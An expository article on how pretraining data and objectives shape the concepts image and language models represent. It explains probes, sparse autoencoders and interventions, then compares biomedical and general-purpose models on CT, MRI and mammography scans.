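# How pretraining data shapes the concepts a model represents internally

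## What it means for a model to represent a concept

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Training runs the network on many examples and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its answers. A trained network can respond differently to scans with and without a liver, or to honest and dishonest statements, even though nobody wrote a definition of a liver or a lie into its weights. A concept is a distinction of this kind among inputs. Most of the examples come from pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, which raises the question of how much the pretraining data determines which concepts a network learns.

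Medical imaging allows a fairly direct comparison between models trained on different data. Suppose two image models, one trained on medical scans and the other on everyday photographs, receive the same CT slice (a cross-sectional X-ray image) through the upper abdomen. The medical model might distinguish liver, kidney and spleen because its training images contained thousands of each. The other model's training images contained few organs, so it might sort the slice by texture, brightness and outline. It could still separate livers from kidneys, since the two look different. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) compares a biomedical and a general-purpose model in this way, but its results are hard to interpret without first defining what it means for a model to "represent" a liver.

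### Representations and stages of training

A model's representation of an input is the list of numbers, called activations, that it computes internally for that input. Networks compute in layers, each using the output of the previous one, so the same input has a different representation at every layer. Some image models also keep a separate list for each patch of the image, which lets researchers investigate where in the image a response comes from.

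A concept in this sense need not be one that people already have. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across different contexts, and notes that it may have no natural description in words. For example, a network may consistently sort medical images by a property that no radiologist has named.

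What a network learns depends on both its data and its training objective, the task it is scored on during training, such as predicting labels, matching images to their captions, or predicting the next word of a text. Pretraining is domain-specific when the data comes from one field, such as mammography, and generic when the data is broad and wasn't chosen for the field in question, such as everyday photographs or web text. Developers often then fine-tune the pretrained model, training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. Language models may go through midtraining, a shorter stage of training on selected documents, and then post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) that turn a text predictor into an assistant. A concept found in a finished model could have come from any of these stages.

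### Reading a concept out with a linear probe

Calcifications are small deposits of calcium that appear as bright specks on a mammogram, and some patterns of them are an early sign of cancer. Mammo-CLIP is a model pretrained on mammograms paired with radiologists' reports. Saying that Mammo-CLIP represents suspicious calcification could mean that the concept can be read from the model's representations, that the concept has its own feature in those representations, or that changing the concept inside the model changes the output. Each claim is stronger than the one before it and needs different evidence.

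The usual test of readability is a linear probe. A researcher freezes the model, collects its representations of labelled images, and trains a simple classifier on them. For a representation *h*, the classifier computes the score *w*·*h* + *b* by multiplying each number in *h* by a learned weight, summing the results and adding a learned constant. The classifier is kept simple so that a good result mostly reflects what was already in the representation. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the method to Alain and Bengio, who used it to follow how representations change from layer to layer.

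Calcification passes this test easily. In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) ran representations from the frozen Mammo-CLIP through a sparse autoencoder, described below, and then detected calcification with a single classification layer, obtaining an AUC of 0.933. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with calcification scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using the autoencoder lowered the AUC by less than 2%.

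A high score still has several possible explanations. A flexible probe can fit labels unrelated to the representation, so researchers also train it on a control task with randomly assigned labels. Barez and colleagues call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity. A probe that reached 90% on the real labels and 85% on random ones would show little about the representation. The probe may also have picked up something that merely correlates with calcification in the dataset, such as the look of images from a clinic that sees more cancer. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, therefore separates weak decodability, where a probe works on new inputs of the same kind, from strong decodability, where the same probe keeps working after researchers alter the factors the property depends on. For mammograms, this would mean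 editing the specks out of an image, leaving the rest alone, and checking that the score falls.

A poor result from a linear probe does not prove that the concept is absent, either. As the survey of the linear representation hypothesis points out, a linear probe may miss information that a non-linear one recovers.

### A feature of its own

A probe can use every number in the representation, weighted however works best, so it can succeed even when a concept is spread over hundreds of units that also encode other things. A stronger claim is that the model has a feature for calcification, meaning a direction or unit in its representations that responds to calcification. The feature is monosemantic if it responds only to that one coherent concept.

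Individual units, or neurons, often fail this standard. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are particular combinations of units, often with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network that rewrites each representation using only a few of its many features. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of SAEs, motivates this sparsity by noting that a whole dataset may span a great many concepts, while a single sentence or image contains only a few.

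The SAE works in steps, and the model under study stays frozen throughout:

1. The encoder takes a representation *x* and computes a score for every feature, usually for many more features than *x* has numbers.
2. A sparsity rule sets most of the scores to zero. One version keeps only the *k* largest. Another adds a penalty during training that grows with the size of the scores.
3. The decoder multiplies each surviving score by that feature's direction, a fixed list of numbers learned in training, and adds the results to form a reconstruction *x̂*.
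4. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between *x* and *x̂*. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this error small over many inputs.

If a penalty enforces sparsity, training minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …), where the *f*s are the feature scores, all zero or positive, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In a toy example, each representation has two numbers, and the SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder scores each feature by multiplying its direction and the representation number by number, then adding the products. The sparsity rule keeps only the largest score.

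| Representation | Scores of features 1, 2, 3 | Kept | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 3, 4, 5 | feature 3, at 5 | (3, 4) | 0 |
| (3, 1) | 3, 1, 2.6 | feature 1, at 3 | (3, 0) | 1 |

Feature 3 describes the first input exactly. The second input loses its smaller component, which appears as error. The first input can also be described exactly as feature 1 at strength 3 plus feature 2 at strength 4. The penalty version of the rule selects feature 3 alone, because a total activity of 5 incurs a smaller penalty than a total of 7. That choice comes from the SAE, and we can't tell from the pair (3, 4) whether the model itself processes it as one thing or two.

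The features also have no labels, so researchers look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and infer what they have in common. Increasingly, they use a language model to do this.

Nakka trained an SAE with 16,384 features on Mammo-CLIP's representations, which have 2,048 numbers at each position in the image. He ranked the features by their average activity on images with suspicious calcification and checked whether the leading ones responded at the places annotators had marked. He scored them by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and here counted a predicted box as correct if it overlapped enough with a marked one. In the pretrained model, the top feature scored 0.057, and none of the leading ten exceeded 0.085. After fine-tuning on the calcification task, the top feature scored 0.256, while the AUC rose only from 0.933 to 0.979. So before fine-tuning, calcification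 was easy to read out, but none of the leading features picked out the specks themselves.

Part of that gap may come from the method. Nakka trained the SAE on the fine-tuned model and reused it on the pretrained one, which favours the fine-tuned model. Ranking by average activity also promotes features that are active on nearly every image.

A concept can also lack a feature of its own because the SAE has split it across many. *Auditing Clinical Concept Fragmentation in Sparse Medical Vision–Language Representations* measures this with a score for the effective number of features each clinical concept uses. On chest X-rays, the score was 76.9 for a baseline SAE method and 22.3 for a method that used radiology reports to pull related features together, which is still far more than one feature per concept.

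### Changing the output

A representation may carry information that no later step of the computation uses, so a successful probe or an interpretable feature doesn't show that the model uses the concept. To test whether it does, researchers intervene on the representation and observe the effect on the output.

Amnesic probing removes the concept from the representation *h* by subtracting the component along the direction *w* that a probe has found: *h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²)*w*. If *h* is (3, 4) and *w* is (1, 0), the edited representation is (0, 4). Activation patching instead copies the relevant part of the representation from one input into the computation for another. If a patch from a mammogram with calcification raises the calcification score of a mammogram without it, the copied part carries information that the output depends on.

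Such tests often distinguish what a model contains from what it uses. *ICON decomposition* (2026), a paper on detecting shortcuts in neural networks, cites amnesic experiments by Elazar and colleagues in which removing a property often left the model's predictions unchanged. This result also needs careful interpretation, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, or the removal may have been incomplete.

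SAE features need the same scrutiny. A feature could respond to every calcification in a dataset and have no influence on the model's estimate of breast density. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) used the link between the blood thinner warfarin and a clotting test to see whether altering features in a model of patient records would change the patient histories it generated. The effects were larger than those of random alterations in three of four conditions, but they were not statistically significant. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) starts from a probe direction that does affect behaviour and tests whether the SAE features closest to that direction are the ones that produce the effect.

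For calcification, the evidence of use is good but coarse. When Nakka set more than ten of the top features to zero, the AUC dropped sharply, and in several cases keeping as few as ten restored nearly all of it, so the output clearly depends on this small group. However, the group combined the top features for images with the finding and for images without it, and one of these features responds to a patch of background in both. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a single calcification feature caused the effect. In the pretrained model, the output also came from a classification layer added after pretraining, so the intervention shows what that layer uses but little about what Mammo-CLIP did with calcification before the layer was added.

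A model can use a concept without holding the corresponding value. For example, a language model might use the distinction between honest and dishonest statements to spot a lie in a story, yet still tell lies itself.

### Internal ontology

A model's internal ontology is the set of concepts it represents and the relations among them. Two models can share a concept but represent it as a different kind of thing. For example, both could have a feature for calcification, but one might place it close to masses and other signs of disease, while the other places it close to dust and scratches, which are also small and bright.

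Comparing ontologies involves three questions that are easy to confuse: which concepts a model represents, how cleanly it separates them, and whether they match the categories people use. A model can represent every finding in a radiology textbook without separating them cleanly, and it can also have monosemantic features for distinctions that no textbook makes.

*Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* examines a model trained on MIMIC-IV, a large collection of electronic health records (EHRs). The learned features formed a clinical ontology distinct from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the official human scheme for sorting diagnoses, and were organised by prevalence in the records. Some single features were candidate matches for known syndromes, and the model built these from simpler features in earlier layers. Patching activations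 between linked features had measurable effects downstream.

Feature activity also lined up with ICD-based patient groups that the researchers had held back for testing, so the model had evidently learned much of what the official codes record but arranged it differently. A language model produced the interpretations, and the syndromes are only candidates until clinicians have examined them.

The records model that Sainsbury and colleagues studied shows how such categories can form. In its first layer, 45.7% of the SAE features responded to a single type of entry, such as one laboratory result. By the seventh layer, only 0.5% did, and the average feature responded to about 30 types. One feature responded to benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol together. These drugs belong to different classes, but they occur together in the records because intensive-care patients sedated on a ventilator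 typically receive them in combination. However, only 21% of the individual features recurred when the researchers retrained the SAE from different random starting points.

### What an SAE leaves out

An SAE's description of a model's representations depends on the data used to train the SAE, which may differ from the data used to train the model. In the toy example, suppose the SAE's training data had contained almost nothing like (3, 4), so that it never formed feature 3. With one active feature allowed, the best remaining description of (3, 4) is feature 2 at strength 4. The reconstruction is then (0, 4), and the squared error rises from 0 to 9, even though the model's representation has not changed.

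*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two SAEs trained on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. They had the same size and training settings, but one was trained on general text, mostly from the web, and the other on chatbot conversations. Each SAE explained more of the variance in the model's representations than the other did on the kind of text it was trained on. On conversations, the conversation SAE explained 81% and the general-text SAE 75%. On general text, the general-text SAE explained 81% and the conversation SAE 74%. Only one SAE was trained on each dataset, so chance may account for some of the difference.

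The effect appears in medicine too. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on representations of about 195,000 medical questions and answers from Google's Gemma 2 language models. These SAEs explained roughly 15 to 20% more variance than existing general-purpose SAEs for the same models, and their features included ones for specific conditions such as infectious mononucleosis. The researchers attribute the difference to an SAE's fixed number of features, which training allocates to whatever is frequent in the data.

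A concept missing from an SAE may therefore well be present in the model. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier work on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which could list all the boroughs of London when asked, although an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. Which features an SAE learns also depends partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data with different random starting points, and in one case with large SAEs, only 30% of the features were shared. They recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful decomposition rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

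Probes can fill some of these gaps, because researchers can use them to test for a concept they suspect a model represents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* compared probes with SAE features at detecting whether a language model recognises that a question has an answer. Probes did better on the kind of data they were trained on, while SAE features generalised inconsistently to other kinds. But probes can find only concepts that someone has labelled, so researchers still depend on SAEs and similar unsupervised methods to find the others. When two models yield different features for the same CT slice, the difference may therefore come from the models or from the SAEs.

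## A biomedical and a general-purpose model compared on CT and MRI scans

Wesp and colleagues ran two pretrained image models on the same 909,873 slices from CT and MRI scans and trained SAEs on the resulting representations. The models were BiomedParse, which was trained on medical images, and DINOv3, which was trained mostly on photographs from Instagram. DINOv3 had cleaner anatomical features on the study's main measure, and they inferred that a rich representation matters more for clean features than alignment with the medical domain. Whether the result supports that inference depends on how the two models were trained and how the measure defines a clean feature.

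### How the two models learned

BiomedParse takes an image and a phrase such as "enhancing tumor in brain MRI" and marks the pixels that belong to the named object, a task called segmentation. Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2024) assembled its training data from 45 public datasets in which annotators had outlined objects by hand or with the help of software. This gave them 3.4 million examples from 1.1 million images, each with an image, an outline and the name of the outlined object. They used the language model GPT-4 to help sort the names into a hierarchy, with organs, abnormalities and tissue seen under a microscope at the top, followed by 15 broad groups, such as heart and tumour, and then 82 specific types, such as the left ventricle.

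During training, an image encoder computes a representation of the image, and a text encoder does the same for the phrase. A decoder combines the two and gives every pixel a probability of belonging to the named object. Training adjusts the network to bring these probabilities closer to the annotators' outline. A separate classifier predicts the object's broad group from the image, which pushes the image encoder towards representing the categories in the hierarchy. Zhao and colleagues initialised the image encoder from Focal, an existing general-purpose network, so BiomedParse also has some generic pretraining.

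Wesp and colleagues describe concepts that emerge without labels. Their SAEs were trained without labels, but BiomedParse was pretrained on images in which annotators had named and outlined many organs, so at least its organ features drew on labels. Of the two models, only DINOv3 could have formed such features without anyone naming an organ.

Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, used self-supervised training, in which the images themselves provide the task. Two copies of the network take part. Training adjusts one copy, the student, while the other, the teacher, is a running average of the student's past weights. Each image yields two large crops and eight small ones, and training pushes the student's output for one crop towards the teacher's output for another. A crop of a dog's ear and a crop of the whole dog should therefore end up with similar representations. A second term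 in the loss (the quantity that training minimises) hides patches of the image from the student and scores how well it predicts the teacher's representation of them. A third, smaller term spreads the representations of different images apart. The total is

L = L_image + L_patch + 0.1 × L_spread.

None of the terms uses a label.

DINOv3's training images came mainly from a pool of about 17 billion in public Instagram posts. Siméoni and colleagues grouped these by visual similarity and sampled evenly across the groups, which left 1.689 billion images and kept the most common subjects from dominating. They added images similar to those in selected research datasets, and some public collections such as ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs. They did not choose the images for medical use, though a pool that large probably contains some scans that people had posted. The model in the comparison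 is a smaller version with about 0.3 billion weights, trained to imitate a DINOv3 model with 6.7 billion.

| | BiomedParse | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | about 1.1 million, medical | about 1.7 billion, mostly from Instagram |
| Labels | names and outlines of objects | none |
| Objective | outline the named object | match crops of an image and predict hidden patches |
| Type of image encoder | focal modulation network | vision transformer |
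| Starting point | a general-purpose network | a larger DINOv3 model as teacher |
| Numbers per representation | 1,536 | 1,024 |

### The scans and the SAEs

The slices come from TotalSegmentator, a public collection of scans with labels for anatomical structures. *Few-Shot Learning for Medical Image Segmentation Using 3D U-Net and Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, which used the collection, reports that it has 1,204 CT scans and 104 labelled structures: 27 organs, 59 bones, 10 muscles and 8 vessels. Existing AI models produced some of the labels, annotators corrected them where necessary, and radiologists supervised the work. Wesp and colleagues used later releases, which include MRI.

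According to the study's code repository, pwesp's *SAIL*, the researchers sliced each scan in three directions: across the body, from side to side, and from front to back. They kept all scans from three institutions for testing, so classifiers could not score higher by relying on the look of a particular hospital's images.

This precaution does not cover BiomedParse's own pretraining. Microsoft's *BiomedParseData*, the page for the model's training data, lists TotalSegmentator among the sources, so the model may have trained on some of the scans in the comparison, along with their organ outlines. However, the list may not match the data used to train the tested version. On the same site, YongchengYAO pointed out in *Complete List of BiomedParseData and Raw Datasets List* that some datasets were added after the first release. If BiomedParse did train on these scans, it had an advantage, which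 makes DINOv3's higher score more surprising.

Wesp and colleagues used Matryoshka SAEs, which arrange their features in nested groups. Each group has to reconstruct the representation on its own, which encourages broad features in the smallest groups and finer ones in the rest. The researchers trained 32 configurations per model, varying the number of features from 128 to 8,192 and how many could be active at once. As a baseline, they also trained SAEs on representations from a network with BiomedParse's architecture but random weights.

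### How the study scores a feature

To score a feature, Wesp and colleagues take the ten images that activate it most strongly and compare the organs labelled in them ("organ" here includes bones, muscles and vessels). The monosemanticity score is

M = C × S.

C measures coherence. For each pair of images, the Jaccard overlap is the number of organs they share divided by the number that appear in either, and C is the mean over all pairs. S measures specificity:

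S = 1 − H / log 121,

where 121 is the number of possible labels and H is the entropy of the labels across the ten images, a measure of how widely they are spread. If *n* organs appear equally often, H is log *n*. S is therefore 1 when only one organ appears and 0 when all 121 appear equally often.

If all ten images show only the liver and the spleen, every pair matches, so C is 1. The two organs appear equally often, so S = 1 − 0.693/4.796, or about 0.86, and M is also 0.86.

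Now suppose five images show the liver and spleen and the other five show a lung and the heart. Of the 45 possible pairs of images, the 20 within the two groups match perfectly and the 25 across them share no organs, so C = 20/45, or about 0.44. The four organs appear equally often, so S is about 0.71 and M is about 0.32. The score falls, as it should for a feature that responds to two unrelated things.

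The other two cases in the table are less reassuring.

| Organs in the ten images | C | S | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver and spleen in all ten | 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Liver in all ten, with the spleen in five and the right kidney in the other five | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Liver and spleen in five, lung and heart in five | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| The same 30 organs in all ten | 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The score compares everything labelled in the images, whether or not the feature responds to it. A feature that responds only to the liver could therefore produce the second row, losing almost half its possible score because the structures around the liver vary from slice to slice.

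In the last row, the ten images are completely consistent, but the feature scores lower than the one above it, whose images mix abdomen and chest. Slices with many labels are common in this data. A slice that runs the length of the trunk passes through many ribs and vertebrae, and more than half of the 104 CT labels are bones. Even a feature that reliably picked out such slices could not score much above 0.3.

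The score also misses concepts unrelated to which organs are present. For example, a feature for metal implants might respond to a hip implant in one scan and a spinal implant in another. Those scans would share few organs, so the feature would score close to zero no matter how reliably it detected metal.

### What the comparison found

Wesp and colleagues score each SAE configuration by averaging M over its ten best features. The results for the two models barely overlap.

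| Measure | DINOv3 | BiomedParse |
|---|---|---|
| Monosemanticity across 32 configurations | 0.356–0.714 | 0.036–0.394 |
| Features scoring above a null baseline | 3,577 | 3,682 |
| AUC of linear probes on the full representations | 0.912 | 0.907 |
| Features for which a judge's first choice was correct, out of 100 | 83 | 70 |

Ten perfectly coherent features would match DINOv3's best score, 0.714, if the images for each showed about four organs. BiomedParse's best score, 0.394, would correspond to about 18 organs, or to fewer organs and less agreement between the images. Only DINOv3's weakest configurations fall within BiomedParse's range, so the gap does not depend on a favorable choice of SAE settings.

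DINOv3's advantage depends on comparing only the ten best features, out of as many as 8,192. BiomedParse had slightly more features that beat the null baseline, the score expected of a feature with no real connection to anatomy. DINOv3's best features are cleaner, but there is no sign that it has more anatomical features overall.

The random network's scores overlap with those of the trained BiomedParse, so some of the score must come from sources other than pretraining. The scans themselves are a likely source, because neighbouring slices look alike and contain the same organs, and even an untrained network tends to give similar images similar representations. An SAE can then find features whose top images agree on anatomy even though the network has learned nothing about it. Wesp and colleagues ran this control only with BiomedParse's architecture. An untrained vision transformer might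 score higher or lower than the random network, so it is unclear how much of DINOv3's 0.714 came from its training.

The linear probes predicted scan type (CT or MRI), slice direction, patient sex, patient age group, and which anatomical structures were present. They performed almost equally well on the two models' full representations, before any SAE was applied, even though the best SAE features differed greatly in how cleanly they separated anatomy.

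BiomedParse's SAEs reconstructed the original representations more faithfully than the general-purpose model's, explaining up to 94.1% of the variance. With only ten SAE features, its probes also recovered more of the performance obtained with all 1,536 numbers, up to 87.8%.

Broad features can be efficient, which may explain why a model with less monosemantic features needs fewer of them. A feature that is active on every slice through the upper abdomen helps to predict the liver, spleen, stomach and both kidneys, but this breadth lowers its monosemanticity score. A narrow feature may be more useful to a clinician who wants to know why a model flagged a scan, whereas a broad one may work better in a classifier limited to a few features.

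Wesp and colleagues selected one SAE per model for the later tests, using a ranking that combined monosemanticity with performance recovery. The two SAEs differ in sparsity, so comparisons between them reflect sparsity as well as the models.

In one such comparison, MedGemma, a Google medical model that handles images and text, wrote a description of what each feature responds to, based on the feature's top images and their metadata. A judge then had to identify the correct match, and its first choice was right for 83 of 100 DINOv3 features and 70 of 100 BiomedParse features. The gap of 13 is about twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the code sends features to MedGemma in order of monosemanticity and usefulness, with the most interpretable first, so the results are weak evidence about a typical feature.

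Wesp and colleagues also used the SAE features to find similar images. They reduced each slice to its most active features and their strengths, and retrieval with these short lists preserved much of the anatomical similarity found with the full representations. They then used the written descriptions of the features to search by text. A language model matches a clinical query to feature descriptions, and the system returns images in which those features are active. They report only one text query, which illustrates how the search works but isn't enough to show how often it succeeds or which model supports it better.

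### Does richness matter more than domain alignment?

Wesp and colleagues attribute DINOv3's cleaner features to a richer representation, which they think outweighed BiomedParse's closer fit to medicine. Their explanation requires that DINOv3 does have the richer representation and that BiomedParse does fit medicine more closely. It also requires that the score captures clean medical concepts in general, and that no other difference between the models explains the gap in scores.

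The claim about alignment is the best supported. BiomedParse was trained on medical images, possibly including the test collection itself, so it was aligned with medicine as a whole. But it was only partly aligned with the anatomical labels used for scoring. Its 82 object types cover nine kinds of medical image and include cells and tumours, so they cannot include a separate type for each of the 104 structures labelled in the CT scans.

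Richness is harder to define. If it means that a representation carries more information about the scans, the two models barely differ, with probe AUCs of 0.912 and 0.907. If it means variety in the training data, DINOv3 had more, with roughly 1,500 times as many images. But the study did not vary the amount or variety of data while holding the rest constant, so it offers no evidence that variety produced the cleaner features. If richness means having cleaner features, it cannot explain why they are cleaner.

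The score covers only anatomy, not medical concepts in general. Wesp and colleagues acknowledge that their data shows normal anatomy, though the scans may not all be normal, since *Cloud-based large-scale curation of medical imaging data using AI segmentation* describes the CT scans used to develop TotalSegmentator as coming from patients with a range of pathologies. Either way, the labels do not mark disease. BiomedParse's training data named and outlined tumours, but even an excellent tumour feature would not raise its score unless the tumours happened to occur among the same few organs.

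Disease is also where medical pretraining could plausibly help most. A lung has a large, distinct outline, and a model trained on photographs has learned a lot about shapes. The difference between a harmless nodule and a suspicious one is subtler and rarely appears in everyday photographs. No clinician judged either model's features, so it is also unknown whether the high-scoring ones correspond to anything a radiologist would find useful.

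The assumption that nothing else explains the gap is the weakest. The models differ in every row of the first table above, and several of these differences could affect the score. For example, DINOv3's training compares outputs for whole crops, which directly shapes the kind of summary an SAE receives, one list of numbers per slice. Most of BiomedParse's training concerns individual pixels, and the decoder takes the target organ from the phrase. The image encoder therefore has to keep enough detail for any organ a user might name, but its training does less to make it sort whole slices by their contents. This could lower BiomedParse's score even if both models had trained on the same images. The broad-group classifier has the opposite effect, and only an experiment could show which effect is larger.

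Siméoni and colleagues provide direct evidence that changing the training objective can change a representation even when the data stays the same. Late in training, their model had become worse at describing individual patches of an image. They added a term to the loss that kept the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the model. When linear probes were used to label the regions of a scene, the average overlap with the correct regions then rose from 50.3% to 55.7%, while accuracy at classifying whole images stayed at about 88%. If the two versions had also been trained on different data, a researcher comparing only the finished models might easily have attributed the improvement to the data.

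### From two models to the effect of a corpus

The comparison is evidence against the view that a model needs domain-specific data to develop clean anatomical features. DINOv3 was trained on a non-medical corpus without organ labels, yet its best features were more closely tied to small sets of organs than BiomedParse's were. The SAEs were trained on medical slices, but this didn't change DINOv3's weights, so the distinctions between organs must already have been recoverable from its representations.

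Researchers can isolate the effect of the corpus only by training the same network in the same way on different images, so this comparison can't show that medical data has little effect on a model's concepts, or that everyday photographs are the better corpus. Siméoni and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind when they chose their data. They trained one model on the raw Instagram pool and another on a selection from it balanced across visual groups, with the same number of training steps. The balanced selection raised the score on iNaturalist, a test of recognising plant and animal species, from 70.1 to 81.3, but raised the ImageNet score only from 84.8 to 85.4. Changing only the balance of the corpus therefore made a large difference to some distinctions and very little to others. The experiment measured what probes and similar tests could read out, and did not look for separate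 features.

BiomedParse allows a similar comparison, because its image encoder began as Focal. Zhao and colleagues found that BiomedParse's representations predicted whether tumours in images of colon tissue were malignant more accurately than Focal's did. The two have the same architecture, so the improvement came from the medical training. However, the tissue images appear to come from GlaS, which Microsoft also lists among BiomedParse's data sources, so the result may not carry over to unfamiliar images. The medical training also added organ names and outlines, not just new images. Training SAEs on Focal's representations of the TotalSegmentator slices would show whether this combination made BiomedParse's anatomical features cleaner or less clean than Focal's. Separating the effect of the images from that of the labels would require another model, trained on the same medical images without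 the outlines.

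## Mammography: how the measuring tool affects which concepts are found

A mammogram study seems to contradict the CT and MRI result. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (Salahuddin, Dorszewski et al., 2025) compared an image network trained on ImageNet with the same network after further training on mammograms, and found more clinical concepts after the mammography training. The researchers labeled each neuron with a term such as "calcification" or "goblet", using a model that matches images to text, and counted the terms rather than using SAEs.

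Both networks are EfficientNet-B5, so they share an architecture, unlike BiomedParse and DINOv3. The mammography network is the image encoder of *Mammo-CLIP*. Ghosh, Poynton and colleagues (2024) started from ImageNet weights and trained it together with BioClinicalBERT, a text encoder for clinical language, on 25,355 mammograms and their reports from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. Training pulls each mammogram's representation towards that of its own report and away from those of other patients' reports. For the version in this comparison, they added VinDr-Mammo, a public dataset of 20,000 mammograms from Vietnam. It has annotations but no reports, so they made reports by inserting the annotations into sentences prepared by a radiologist.

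### How neuron labelling works

Neuron labelling requires the network being studied, a set of probe images, a list of concepts, and a labeller, which is a model with an image encoder and a text encoder.

1. The labeller computes a representation of each probe image and each concept. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products gives the similarity between an image and a concept. The results form a matrix with a row for each image and a column for each concept.
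2. The network under study processes the same images. The researchers average each neuron's activation over all positions in an image, which leaves one number per neuron and image.
3. For each neuron, they take the images with the highest activations, usually 100, and use the matrix to score how well each concept fits them.
4. The concept with the highest score becomes the neuron's label.
5. They discard labels whose scores fall below a threshold.

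The score of a concept *t* for a neuron is

log E[*p*(*t* | *B*)] − λ log *p*(*t*),

where *B* is the neuron's group of top images, *p* is a probability derived from the matrix, and λ is a constant, set here to 1. The first term is high when the labeller finds the concept probable for the top images. The second corrects for how probable the concept is in general, so that a term that fits every mammogram, such as "breast", does not become the label of every neuron.

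Suppose a neuron responds strongly to images 1 and 2 out of four probe images, and both show calcifications. To compute a simplified version of the score, we divide a concept's average probability in those two images by its average in all four and take the logarithm.

| Concept | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calcification | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.47 |
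| Dense tissue | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.92 |
| Implant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.92 |

The neuron's label is therefore "calcification".

The threshold follows *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025), which used the average score in each layer because scores vary with the concept list and the probe images. To compare two networks, Salahuddin and colleagues instead required both to meet the higher of their two averages.

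Their list has 763 terms. They worked with two radiologists to compile 369 mammography terms from BI-RADS (the standard reporting system for breast imaging), VinDr-Mammo's findings and synthetic reports, and the radiologists' suggestions. The other 394 are everyday words for materials, natural things, objects and colours.

### What the labels showed

Salahuddin and colleagues used VinDr-Mammo images as probes and labelled neurons in an early, a middle and a late layer. The mammography network had higher average scores in every layer and more distinct labels overall, both clinical and everyday. Its leading categories consistently included interpretations and findings such as types of calcification. The ImageNet network had no stable pattern. Clinical categories led in its middle layers, but its last layer mixed clinical and everyday terms, including "Shih-Tzu" and "goblet".

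The mammography network's labels covered 240 of the 369 mammography terms and 58 of the 394 everyday words. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers counted 54 mammography terms that the network had missed. Of these, 24 belong to ultrasound or MRI, such as "radial folds", so a network trained on mammograms is unlikely to represent them. Another six concern architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue that can be a sign of cancer. The researchers suggest that it was rare in the training data and is hard to see.

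All five of the best-scoring terms for neuron 242 in the last layer contained the word "calcification", and its top five images each showed several calcifications. A radiologist confirmed three of the terms, but "secretory calcification" did not appear in the images, and "stable calcification" can't be judged from a single examination. The neuron seems to respond to calcifications, but its labels are more specific than the evidence supports.

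This is compatible with Nakka's finding that none of the leading SAE features in the pretrained Mammo-CLIP picked out the specks. Neuron labelling averages activations over the whole image, so a neuron can be labelled "calcification" even if it doesn't respond where the specks are.

The evidence that neuron 451 responds to implants is weaker. The researchers tested it on 84 images from EMBED, a collection from Emory University, half of them with implants. Four of its five top images contained implants, but a random ranking would do at least as well about 18% of the time, so in a layer with hundreds of neurons, many would do so by chance. Four of its five top terms mentioned implants, which is better evidence, although one of those four was "peri-implant fluid", which mammograms can't show.

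### Concepts gained and lost in fine-tuning

Salahuddin and colleagues then fine-tuned the mammography network separately on four tasks: classifying breast density, assigning a BI-RADS cancer category, detecting masses and detecting suspicious calcifications. Mammo-CLIP was the labeller both before and after fine-tuning, so these comparisons are fairer than the one between the ImageNet and mammography networks.

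Average scores rose in every layer. The number of mass-related terms hardly changed after training on masses, and density-related terms became slightly fewer after training on density. The calcification task had the clearest effect:

| Only before fine-tuning | Only after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| amorphous calcification | dystrophic calcification |
| suture calcification | skin calcification |
| rod-like | secretory calcification |
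| | rim-like calcification |
| | eggshell calcification |
| | diffusely scattered punctate calcification |
| | calcifications in a mass |

Most of the new terms describe benign calcifications, whereas amorphous calcification can indicate cancer. The network was trained to find suspicious calcifications, but it must recognise benign ones too in order to tell them apart. The consulted radiologists also noted that benign calcifications can be larger and denser, which makes them easier to see. Salahuddin and colleagues add that the labels may reflect the word "calcification" rather than the finer distinctions.

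A term can also disappear from the labels without the network losing the concept. Each neuron keeps only its best label, so a small change in scores can replace "amorphous" with "eggshell" even if the neuron still responds to both. The fine-tuned network also sets the threshold for the original network because its average score is higher. Dorszewski and colleagues fine-tuned other networks to recognise bird species and blood cells, and found that the number of distinct labels generally fell and that the labels shifted towards the task. Their counts also measure changes in labels, so they may overstate how much a network has lost.

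### When the labeller changes with the network

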